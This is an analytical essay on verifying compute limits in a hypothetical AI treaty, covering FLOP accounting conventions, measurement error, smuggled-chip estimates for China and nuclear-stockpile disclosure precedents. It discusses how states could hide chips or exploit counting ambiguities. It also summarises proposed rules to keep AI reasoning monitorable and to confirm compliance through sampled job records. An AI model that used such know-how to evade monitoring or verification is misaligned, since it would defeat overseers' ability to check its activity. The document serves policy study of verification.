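A cap on research's share of compute also allows research to grow with the company. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a company's compute grew fourfold a year and it cut research from 64 to 15 percent of the total, its research compute would return to its old level in about 13 months.

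Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With labour held constant, cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent would slow research to 52 percent of its original speed. A year of fourfold growth in compute would then multiply that speed by 1.87, bringing it back to 97 percent of the original. The company would still be moving at about half the speed of one that had grown equally fast without a cap. So a share is enough for a treaty that aims to slow companies relative to how fast they would otherwise go. A treaty that aims to hold research below a fixed level needs an amount, or a share combined with a cap on chips.

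Auditors need the total in either case because, as Lifland points out, they have to verify how much compute a company has as well as how it divides it. Suppose State A's largest operator truthfully reported that 15 percent of its 1.6 million known chips were doing capabilities research, but had another 200,000 hidden chips all doing the same work. The real share would be 24 percent. Lifland also writes that publishing the allocation matters less than verifying it. The auditors could therefore see the whole inventory while everyone else saw only a percentage, or only whether the operator had complied.

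### Why reports of use are more sensitive

Baker and colleagues judge that reports of ownership are less sensitive than reports of use. In their scheme, a report of use would contain the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the training code and the data. Anyone who obtained these could copy the developer's main product. A report of ownership describes data centres, and that information is less directly useful to a competitor. An enemy could use it to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

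This is a judgement, and it depends on how much each report contains. A notice that an unnamed operator is about to start a run above 10^27 FLOP is a report of use, but it contains no code or weights. State A would probably rather send ten such notices than a register showing which of its 40 sites belongs to the armed forces. The comparison is most useful for rules about methods or models, where someone has to examine the work itself. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer submit that material through secure hardware that releases only the result of the check.

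### Are totals too coarse?

All the figures so far are quantities of compute. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that quantities miss most of what rival governments might want to control. Cankaya's working paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also published, has four kinds of rule in mind:

- Developers keep their models' step-by-step reasoning in a form that people can monitor, and do not put models that reason in unreadable internal code in charge of important decisions.
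- They report AI systems during and after training, using commitments, short strings of digits that fix each version without showing it.
- They use only systems on an approved list, even inside the company.
- Nobody uses AI for banned purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns.

A model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would reveal little about compliance with any of these rules. Suppose State A's armed forces run an approved model on their 100,000 chips. State A's chip total, largest run and share of inference would be the same whether the model was translating documents or running a covert influence campaign abroad, so even exact figures would not help State B tell which it was doing.

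Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every job. Devices on a data centre's network would record the traffic between machines. The other state would receive only commitments to those records, and could later demand that a random sample be examined in a secure environment.

The objection is correct for those four rules, but it does not apply to a limit on chips. A record of every job in State A would not help State B decide whether State A had fewer than 5 million chips. The minimum that states need to report depends on the rule, and Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could skip or simplify some of their checks if a treaty made narrower claims. Negotiators also have a practical reason to begin with quantities, because the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the properties that outsiders can verify now or in the near future. Cankaya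 expects that what governments can verify will largely determine which rules they negotiate.

The working paper argues for detailed evidence, but the resulting report can still be coarse. In the proposed system, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, and the other state receives only an answer in a form both sides agreed in advance. For the approved list, the least informative answer would be a yes or no on whether any unlisted model ran during the period. This is the same kind of answer a chip cap needs, even though it rests on a sample of everything the chips did.

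Part of the objection still holds. Even a limit on research spending, which is a rule about quantities, requires someone to sort every job into the right category before a percentage can be reported. Lifland also wants to use allocation records to enforce a delay before a company uses a new model internally. The published percentages could not show compliance with that delay because they don't identify which model ran.

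The danger could also grow even if every state reported truthfully. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that once needed 27 times as much compute. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. To enforce this, it relies on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and auditors placed inside companies, because compute figures could not show whether someone had found a better method.

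## How accurately compute can be counted

Measurement error sets the finest resolution worth asking for in a compute report. If State A can measure its chips only to within 6 percent, State B learns no more about the real total from a report of 4,013,000 H100-equivalents than from a report of 4.0 million. With the evenly spread prior used earlier, a figure accurate to 1 percent gave State B 6.7 bits of information, and one accurate to 6 percent gives 4.1.

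The extra digits can still do harm, because they can reveal a state's growth even when its totals are inexact. Suppose the 6 percent error comes from a conversion rate between chips that is wrong by the same proportion every year. If State A reports 4,000,000 one year and 4,200,000 the next, each total could be off by about 240,000, but the growth of 200,000 is off by only about 12,000.

### The size of a run

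Analysts usually estimate a training run from the hardware that did it:

run size = chips × peak speed per chip × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

State A's largest site has 800,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent of peak, the site performs 800,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 3.1 million seconds, or about 36 days.

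The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula for counting compute. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used H100s for 370,000 chip-hours. With the chips running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

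Operators should know accurately how many chips ran and for how many seconds, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. Chip failures add little error. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, cites an estimate that a failure every three hours reduced achieved speed by only about 1 percent when Meta trained Llama 3. Most of the uncertainty is in the two middle terms, peak speed and the fraction of it achieved.

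For large language models there is another method, which needs no hardware records:

run size ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the words or word fragments it reads. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

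The hardware and parameter methods give similar answers when a developer discloses everything, but they can differ by up to a factor of two when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, partly because it does not require a developer to disclose a model's design or dataset size. A state reporting to a rival would have the same reason to prefer it.

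### Converting different chips into one unit

Even "one H100" can mean different amounts of compute. *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, totals the compute of machines that a US programme makes available to AI researchers. They include about 29,000 GPUs (the H100 is one type) and 27,500 ordinary processors, and together they can do 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP per second. CSET equates this to roughly 5,000 H100s, which implies about 750 trillion FLOP per second for each. At the Commission's figure of 989 trillion, the same machines would equal about 3,800 H100s. The difference probably arises because Nvidia sells faster and slower versions of the H100.

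The invented treaty avoids the problem by fixing the unit at 10^15 FLOP per second. If it had specified only "H100-equivalents" and State A had used the slower version of the H100 as the unit, State A's count would have risen from 4.0 million to 5.3 million, exceeding the 5 million cap even though it had acquired no more chips.

Chips differ even when their compute is counted in the same unit. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that some chips specialise in multiplying many-dimensional blocks of numbers. One operation on such a chip accomplishes more, per unit of data, than one on a GPU multiplying ordinary two-dimensional tables. Chips also differ in how fast they get data from memory, and some have memory built into the chip itself. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares inference chips on memory and communication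 between chips as well as FLOP per second.

A treaty could adopt a richer index of this kind, but negotiators would have to agree on how to weight each feature, and the best weights would probably differ between training and inference. Rated FLOP per second is a cruder measure, but an inspector can look it up.

### Number precision

Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Erben and colleagues describe 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least publicly, and 8-bit training as promising.

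The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. This rule is easy to apply, but two developers can use the same chips for the same time and declare different amounts of compute. Suppose State A's largest site trains a model for 30 days at 40 percent of peak. With 16-bit numbers the run is 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP, below the treaty's threshold for notice. With 8-bit numbers it is 1.7 × 10^27, and State A must announce it. The 8-bit run does about twice as many operations, but each is less precise, so the FLOP count overstates how much more training the model received.

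One remedy is to multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* adds up different chips with one such measure, Total Processing Performance, which US export rules also use. An H100 has the same Total Processing Performance at 8 bits as at 16, because it runs twice as fast at 8 bits.

Precision can also distort a count of chips owned. A data centre with 1,000 H100s and 1,000 chips that match them at 16 bits but run no faster at 8 bits has 2,000 H100-equivalents on a 16-bit scale and 1,500 on an 8-bit scale. Usage logs can be ambiguous too, because one chip may be training a model in 16-bit numbers and running another in 8-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smaller format in such cases, accepting that this may overstate the total.

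### Achieved speed and idle chips

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put the fraction of peak performance achieved in training language models at 20 to 60 percent. State A's largest site could therefore need between 24 days (at 60 percent) and 72 days (at 20 percent) to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. An operator can measure its own fraction once a run is under way, but a notice sent before the run has to rely on a forecast.

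An outside inspector has a harder job. Baker and colleagues note that the fraction can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent across all kinds of AI work, and that no simple measurement shows it.

A report of chips owned doesn't need this fraction, but it needs a rule for idle chips. The 7 percent that Dean and Larsen count as idle in their example includes new chips, chips that are down, and spares kept to replace failed machines. The same share of State A's total would be 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as State C's largest operator has. A cap on chips should probably include idle ones, since their owner can switch them on. The treaty would still have to say whether a chip counts from delivery, installation or first use, because two honest states could otherwise choose differently.

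### Which work belongs to a run

Training a model involves many stages, and developers throw away much of what they compute. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as the main training, later fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training material written by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission does not count tests of the finished model, failed experiments or the training of a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one.

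Erben and colleagues start from the narrower principle of counting compute that directly changes the final model's parameters. They would therefore leave out synthetic data generation, although they acknowledge that the EU's AI Act lists it among the activities to include. They also treat combined models differently. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 2 × 10^26 FLOP each and builds them into one larger model. The Commission would count all ten, for a total of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or twice the invented treaty's threshold. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or a fifth of the threshold. They admit that developers could exploit this to hide FLOP, but had seen no evidence that the practice would become common.

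Another discrepancy arises because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration would be correct under the Commission's rule, which excludes this recomputation, but an inspector who measured the chips' activity would find 50 percent more computation than declared.

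Such ambiguities also tempt developers to choose whichever reading suits them, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that the resulting loopholes can undermine regulation. They want counting standards that are hard to game and don't discourage developers from reducing risks. These aims can conflict. Exempting safety work from the count removes a reason to skimp on it, but Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable.

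### How large an error to expect

The Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method, provided that they document their assumptions and uncertainties and that, in their best judgement, the result is accurate within 30 percent of the reported figure. The margin partly reflects the difficulty of estimating a run's compute before it ends. It is a legal tolerance, so a careful developer's estimate may be much more accurate.

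Under that margin, a developer could honestly report a run of exactly 10^27 FLOP as anything from 0.77 × 10^27 to 1.43 × 10^27. The top of that range is almost twice the bottom, so a second or third digit would mean little. A treaty that used the same margin would also need a rule for runs near its threshold. A run estimated at 0.8 × 10^27 might actually use 1.04 × 10^27 and require notice. Requiring notice of any run estimated at 0.77 × 10^27 or more would remove the doubt, but developers would then have to announce some runs that turn out to be below the threshold.

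Dean and Larsen consider their basic method for checking how a company divides its compute too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but they have not measured this. If the figure means 6 percent of a company's whole compute, State A's largest operator could misreport the use of 96,000 H100-equivalents without auditors noticing. At 40 percent of peak performance, those chips would complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about ten months.

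Baker and colleagues outline three ways to account for compute with power meters and other sensors that don't rely on the operator's own records.

- **Counting chip-hours.** The inspector counts the hours that chips were active, then works out how many hours the declared work should have taken at an efficient speed.
- **Estimating operations from power.** The inspector multiplies the power used by an estimate of how many operations the chips do per unit of energy, and limits how much recomputation the operator may claim.
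- **Matching patterns.** The inspector checks whether power use and data traffic over time look as they should for the declared work.

The number of chip-hours inspectors can account for depends heavily on the share of peak performance they assume. State A's 36-day run uses 694 million chip-hours. If State B's inspectors assume that an efficient operator reaches 60 percent of peak, they can account for only 463 million, and a third of an honest run looks like hidden work. If they assume 40 percent but State A secretly reaches 50, State A needs only 556 million for the declared run and can use the other 139 million for an undeclared run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

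Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best speed achievable in practice and helping honest operators reach it, though they warn that significant error may remain. Estimating operations from power doesn't require assuming that operators reach that speed, but recomputation complicates the estimate, and banning recomputation would make training much less efficient.

Power readings alone are a weak check. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings could leave room for hidden work equal to 1.16 times a machine's declared capacity in the worst case, and 0.059 times under the strictest added conditions.

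### Why the counting rule matters more than decimals

Random errors partly cancel when a state adds up many sites. If State A's 40 sites were equal in size and each miscounted its chips by 5 percent at random, the national total would typically be off by about 0.8 percent. A difference in counting convention affects every site in the same direction, so adding up sites does not reduce it.

State A's total is 4.0 million if it rates its chips at 16 bits. If all of them run twice as fast at 8 bits and it divides that speed by the same 10^15, the total is 8.0 million. State A could honestly report either figure, but the first is 1 million below the cap and the second is 3 million above it. State B would need to know which convention State A had used, and reporting the total to the nearest thousand would not help. If State B rated its own chips at 16 bits and assumed State A had done the same,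 a report of 8.0 million would also lead it to think State A had twice as much compute as it did.

An agreed rule can be somewhat arbitrary and still work. A cap of 10 million at 8 bits would hold State A to the same number of chips as a cap of 5 million at 16 bits, so which precision the negotiators choose matters less than whether both states keep to it.

That holds only while chips keep the same balance between formats. Under a 16-bit rule, a state could buy chips that trade 16-bit speed for very fast 8-bit calculation, and its real capacity would grow faster than its declared total. Erben and colleagues warn that a careless definition of training compute could influence how developers design their training. States would therefore need a way to revise the rule and recalculate old declarations, so that a change of unit is not mistaken for a change in capacity.

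## What rivals can infer from a national total

Suppose State A reports 4.0 million H100-equivalents under a counting rule it has agreed on with State B, and State B believes the report. The figure shows that State A is under the cap. State B's analysts would also use it to estimate how large a model State A could train, how many of its companies could train leading models, and how many copies of a model it could run. They would then compare the figure with what they already knew about State A's chips, and that comparison could reveal more than any of the estimates.

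### Runs, developers and agents

The total puts a ceiling on the size of a training run. If all 4.0 million chips worked on one model for 90 days (7.78 × 10^6 seconds) at 40 percent of peak speed, they would do

4.0 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP

or about twelve times the treaty's threshold for notice. State A could get there only by stopping all other AI work and linking 40 sites that belong to competing companies and the armed forces. Its largest operator alone could reach 5.0 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time, and its largest site 2.5 × 10^27. State B can't work out either figure from the total, because the total doesn't show who holds the chips.

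To estimate how many developers State A can support, a rival must also assume what share of its chips each developer gives to its largest run. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days needs about 320,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent of peak, so State A has room for at most twelve such runs at once. But developers also need chips for experiments and customers. If each gave a quarter of its chips to its largest run, it would need 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and State A could support three developers. In fact, only the largest operator could finish such a run in 90 days with a quarter of its chips. The next largest would take 116 days and the third 193.

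State B might care most about AI agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks step by step with little supervision. Processing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so

agents at once ≈ (chips × peak speed × fraction achieved) / (2 × parameters × tokens per second)

If a model uses a trillion parameters for each token, each agent produces 50 tokens a second, and chips reach 20 percent of peak, State A could run 8 million agents with all its chips. It could run 1.5 million with 19 percent of its chips, the share that serves customers in Dean and Larsen's example. A model that used a tenth as many parameters per token would allow ten times as many agents. These estimates leave out memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can produce text.

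Each step multiplies the declared total by something State B has to guess. Suppose its guesses could be off by a factor of 1.7 for the fraction of peak, 3 for the size of the model and 2 for the speed of the agents. If the errors are independent, the logarithms of these factors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the estimate of agents could be off by a factor of about 4.1 even if the total is exact. Replacing the exact total with a band of 2.5 to 5 million raises that factor to 4.2. For the largest run, where only the fraction of peak is uncertain, the band raises the factor from 1.7 to 1.9. An exact total therefore improves these estimates only slightly, but it is much more useful to State B when State B can subtract something from it.

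### How outsiders count smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute.

A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a Chinese buyer, so Epoch AI estimated both flows. To estimate how many chips left, it added up those alleged to have been diverted in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine tenths of them from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed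 appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported.

Epoch AI reduced these numbers because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25 percent. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents. The assumed detection rate causes most of the uncertainty in this estimate, and it is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

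Epoch AI estimated how many chips buyers received by multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an upper end of 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averaged random draws from this model and a second one, which produced a narrower range than either model alone. The narrower range is justified only if the two models tend to make different errors.

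Other estimates are similar but not independent. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI built part of its resale model on that estimate. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from it and reached a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

Trade statistics are a more independent source. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these chips could also be in the Megaspeed figure, so the two figures can't simply be added.

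Analysts can also estimate the compute at a single large site from satellite images and its power supply. If older chips, with their cooling and networking, need 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and newer ones need 0.7, a 560-megawatt site could hold 400,000 H100-equivalents of older chips or 800,000 of newer ones. This method also misses small sites.

### What an honest total would expose

Epoch AI says the chips publicly alleged to have been smuggled equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. If the median estimate of smuggling is right, China had about 1.86 million in all. If it had honestly declared that total at the end of 2025, any reader could have subtracted the 1.2 million to estimate how much compute was smuggled.

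The table shows how closely a reader could estimate the number of smuggled chips from each of four kinds of declaration. The last column allows for an error of 10 percent either way in the figure for legal supply.

| China's declaration (true total 1.86 million) | Smuggled chips, if legal supply is known exactly | Smuggled chips, if legal supply is known to 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290,000 to 1.6 million (Epoch AI's range) | 290,000 to 1.6 million (Epoch AI's range) |
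| Band, 1.25 to 2.5 million | 50,000 to 1.3 million | 0 to 1.4 million |
| Figure good to 6 percent | 550,000 to 770,000 | 430,000 to 890,000 |
| Figure good to 1 percent | 640,000 to 680,000 | 520,000 to 800,000 |

The band adds almost nothing to Epoch AI's earlier estimate from public evidence, but a national total accurate to within 6 percent removes most of the uncertainty. Improving the accuracy from 6 percent to 1 percent helps a good deal if legal supply is known exactly, but less if it is known only to within 10 percent.

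American officials would also learn how many smuggled chips their enforcement had missed. If the true number was 660,000 and all the publicly alleged chips had arrived, about 380,000 had escaped notice. A second declaration a year later would show whether the number was growing, and officials could look harder for the remaining suppliers. A government that depends on smuggled chips therefore has a reason to leave them out of its declaration, even if its total is far below the cap, though doing so would break the treaty.

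A gap between supply and holdings does not prove smuggling, because even honest accounts don't balance. The Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) compares all the plutonium the US government had made or acquired with what it had used, discarded or still held. About 2.4 tonnes were unaccounted for, against an inventory of 95.4 tonnes. The department thinks much of this was discarded as waste that earlier records understated. An error of the same proportion in China's total would be about 47,000 H100-equivalents, which is small compared with 660,000.

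Chips also fail. If 5 percent of the legally acquired chips were no longer working and China left them out of its total, the calculation would understate smuggling by 60,000 chips.

The units have to match as well. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* both rate chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, whereas the invented treaty uses 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice American rules generally allow. If a treaty counted rented chips toward the user's state, the declaration would include them, and a reader could mistake them for smuggled ones.

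### If outsiders already know most of it

A declared total probably tells rivals little about an open economy, because they already have their own estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five are publicly traded and publish what they spend.

Epoch AI says that 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3 percent of the world's compute, which implies a world total of roughly 22 million. Its customs records suggest that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The American total at the end of 2025 would then be around 16 million. This estimate is rough, partly because the dates don't match, but a rival can make it without any treaty.

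The argument is weaker for a closed economy. Adding 1.2 million to both ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate puts China's total between 1.5 and 2.8 million. If equal percentage steps within that range are equally likely, a declaration accurate to within 6 percent would give a reader 2.4 bits of information. An equally accurate declaration from State A, an open economy whose total rivals had already placed between 3.5 and 4.5 million, would give 1.1 bits.

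Outsiders can also use customs and sales records to estimate China's compute because it buys so much abroad. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If a country made all its own chips, outsiders would have little evidence besides its power use and satellite images.

Intelligence agencies may know more than researchers. ChinaTalk hopes that the US government secretly has a credible estimate of China's compute, but argues that the government can't know how China uses compute without something like a requirement that sellers identify their customers. If such an estimate exists, an honest declaration would confirm it and show which methods had worked. Analysts could then apply those methods to things China had not declared.

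Good outside knowledge of an open economy can expose its military holdings, because it makes subtraction more accurate. Suppose State A's companies hold 3.9 million H100-equivalents and its armed forces hold 100,000. If State B knew the companies' holdings only to within 5 percent, or about 195,000 either way, it would learn almost nothing about the armed forces by subtracting that estimate from an exact national total. If it knew the companies' holdings to within 0.5 percent, it could estimate that the armed forces held between about 80,000 and 120,000. State A could prevent this by rounding its total to the nearest half million, and State B would still have what it needed to check the cap.

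### Why Washington hid, published and hid its warhead total

The American nuclear stockpile is the best-documented case of a government deciding whether to reveal a national total. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) says that early officials hesitated to write the number down even in Top Secret documents, because they feared rivals would learn how few weapons the country had (50 in 1948). The worry eased as the stockpile grew into the tens of thousands, but the government still kept the number secret, mainly to conceal its military strength.

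To protect that one number, it also had to classify anything that might help others work it out, such as the unit cost of weapons, reactor power levels and the flow of material into plants. The review found that this secrecy had held back public debate about safety and nuclear policy. A government hiding its chip total would similarly have to hide chip purchases, power contracts and company accounts.

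Partial releases can reveal more than officials intend. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, whose figures run to 1994, lists the total number of warheads for each year up to 1961. It withholds later totals because some types introduced from 1962 onwards were still in service. But it lists the warheads retired each year up to 1989, and those built each year if their type had since left service. A reader who starts from the 1961 total of 22,229, adds each year's listed production, and subtracts each year's retirements gets 31,005 for 1967. The Pentagon released the actual figure, 31,255, in 2010, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Declassifies Nuclear Stockpile Details to Promote Transparency* (2010). The method is less reliable for later years, because a growing share of the stockpile consisted of types whose production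 was still secret.

Rivals can also work out an average from two totals. The same fact sheet gives the stockpile's combined explosive power, which fell by about 9,500 megatons between 1960 and 1961. The United States retired 1,571 warheads in 1961, so unless it changed the yields of other weapons, the retired ones must have averaged at least 6 megatons each.

Officials had the same worry about materials. Dividing the total plutonium by the number of warheads gives the average amount in each. For tritium, a form of hydrogen that strengthens the explosion, they thought the average might help another country build a weapon that uses it with fewer tests. The Department of Energy's reviewers concluded that plutonium estimates based on averages mattered little. They were not ready to release the tritium total, though, partly because here too officials worried about revealing a shortage. The United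 States had made no tritium since 1988, and half of any stock decays in about 12 years.

The department's published plutonium total combined the military's plutonium with the stock at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, for a 2009 figure of 67.7 tonnes. Dividing that by the 5,113 warheads in the stockpile that year gives 13 kilograms each, which is far too high because Pantex also stores the plutonium cores of dismantled warheads. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Increasing Transparency of Nuclear-warhead and Fissile-material Stocks as a Step toward Disarmament* (2013) notes that the United States disclosed about 14,000 such cores in 2010. Adding these to the warheads makes the divisor nearly four times as large, so that disclosure undid much of the protection the combined figure gave.

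A chip total can reveal an average in the same way. If State B estimated from power supplies that State A's AI data centres use 4.0 gigawatts, and State A declared 4.0 million H100-equivalents, State B could calculate an average of 1.0 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. With the two kinds of chip assumed earlier, that average would imply that about 57 percent of State A's capacity came from newer chips.

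In 2005 the Department of Energy approved releasing totals of deployed strategic warheads "with no sub-aggregation", so that nobody could see how the warheads were divided. In 2010 the Obama administration went further and published the size of the whole stockpile, hoping other countries would follow and that openness would help later arms control talks. Britain and France released more about their arsenals, but Russia and China did not.

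The Trump administration refused to release the 2018 stockpile figure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* calls the refusal unnecessary and warns that it would encourage adversaries to assume the worst. The federation had requested the figure and could not tell why the Pentagon had reversed its policy.

The Biden administration resumed publishing the warhead total in its first year and then stopped. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* suggests that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was probably the reason. TWZ's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed* reports that the government released the totals for the missing years in 2024, including 3,748 warheads for September 2023. These changes seem to have followed politics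 more than any new judgement about what the total would reveal.

Specialists estimated the US nuclear stockpile closely even when its size was secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* reports that, before the 2010 release, two of the federation's researchers had estimated 5,200 warheads, 87 too many. The federation's other article puts the error at only 13 warheads. While the Biden administration was withholding the number, the federation estimated about 3,700, within 2 percent of the figure released later.

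But the federation's researchers had an unusual amount of information. The United States had published older totals and regular figures on its deployed weapons under arms control treaties, and by the 2020s the researchers could start from the official total for 2020. For countries that have never declared their military plutonium, the International Panel on Fissile Materials puts the error in outside estimates at 10 to 30 percent. The precedent supports the claim that a declaration adds little, but only for states that have already disclosed a good deal.

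### Why compute does not fix capability

A rival that knew State A's exact chip total would still know much less about its AI. Daley points out that better algorithms let a compliant training run produce a model that a compute limit was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, if State A's methods were a year behind State B's, its 4.0 million chips would train models about as capable as 1.3 million would in State B. If its methods were a year ahead, its chips would be equivalent to 12 million in State B.

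Two countries could also declare the same total and get different amounts of useful work from it because the software for running their chips differs in quality. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

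Researchers can also make up for a shortage of chips to some extent. Suppose State B has 3 million chips and both states use the same share for research. By Tadepalli's formula for software progress, State A's software would improve about 14 percent faster if both states had equal research labour. State B could close the gap with 27 percent more research labour. A state's chip total doesn't show how many researchers it has, how good they are, or the quality of its training data.

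Daley notes that models that reason at length before answering can gain new abilities without a new training run. A developer can therefore get more out of a finished model by using more inference compute per query. Notices of training runs would not cover this extra compute, but a chip total includes the chips that supply it. State B could infer from a total of 4.0 million chips that State A has the capacity for a great deal of this reasoning, but not whether State A was using its chips that way or had a model good enough to benefit.

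## Adding figures together across sites, companies and agencies

A government may report a national total to hide how much computing power each site, company or agency has. This works if there are many holders of similar size. If State A's 4.0 million H100-equivalents belonged to 400 roughly equal operators, an operator that subtracted its own chips from the total would learn only the sum of the other 399 holdings.

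Compute is rarely spread so evenly. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the market for large-scale compute as concentrated and notes that the most advanced AI research happens at or with a few very large cloud companies. Three operators hold 80 percent of the chips in State A, and a single operator holds 80 percent in State C.

### Three tests for a total

Statistical offices have long had this problem, because a region's mining turnover may come from only one or two mines. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) covers the methods European offices use. Its chapter *Magnitude tabular data* gives three tests for a total X whose contributions, from largest to smallest, are x1, x2, x3 and so on.

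- **Minimum number.** The total is unsafe if it has fewer than a set number of contributors, usually three. With two, each can subtract its own figure and get the other's.
- **Dominance.** The total is unsafe if the n largest contributors make up more than k percent of it.
- **The p-percent rule.** The total is unsafe if X − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1.

The p-percent rule assumes that the second-largest contributor is the reader best placed to estimate the largest contribution. That contributor can subtract its own figure from the total, which leaves X − x2. This estimate is too high by the combined contributions of everyone else, and the rule requires that error to be at least p percent of the largest contribution.

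The limits vary between offices. *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, a 2005 survey of American agencies, describes one agency that required at least three contributors, each with less than 60 percent of the total. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, Linehan and Dineen's manual for Ireland's statistics office, calls an 80 percent limit on the combined share of the two largest contributors a common choice. The table applies these limits and a 10 percent version of the p-percent rule to the two invented states.

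| Test | State A | State C |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 holders | 14, safe | 3, safe |
| Largest holder below 60% of the total | 40%, safe | 80%, unsafe |
| Two largest at most 80% of the total | 65%, safe | 96%, unsafe |
| Everyone else at least 10% of the largest | 87.5%, safe | 5%, unsafe |

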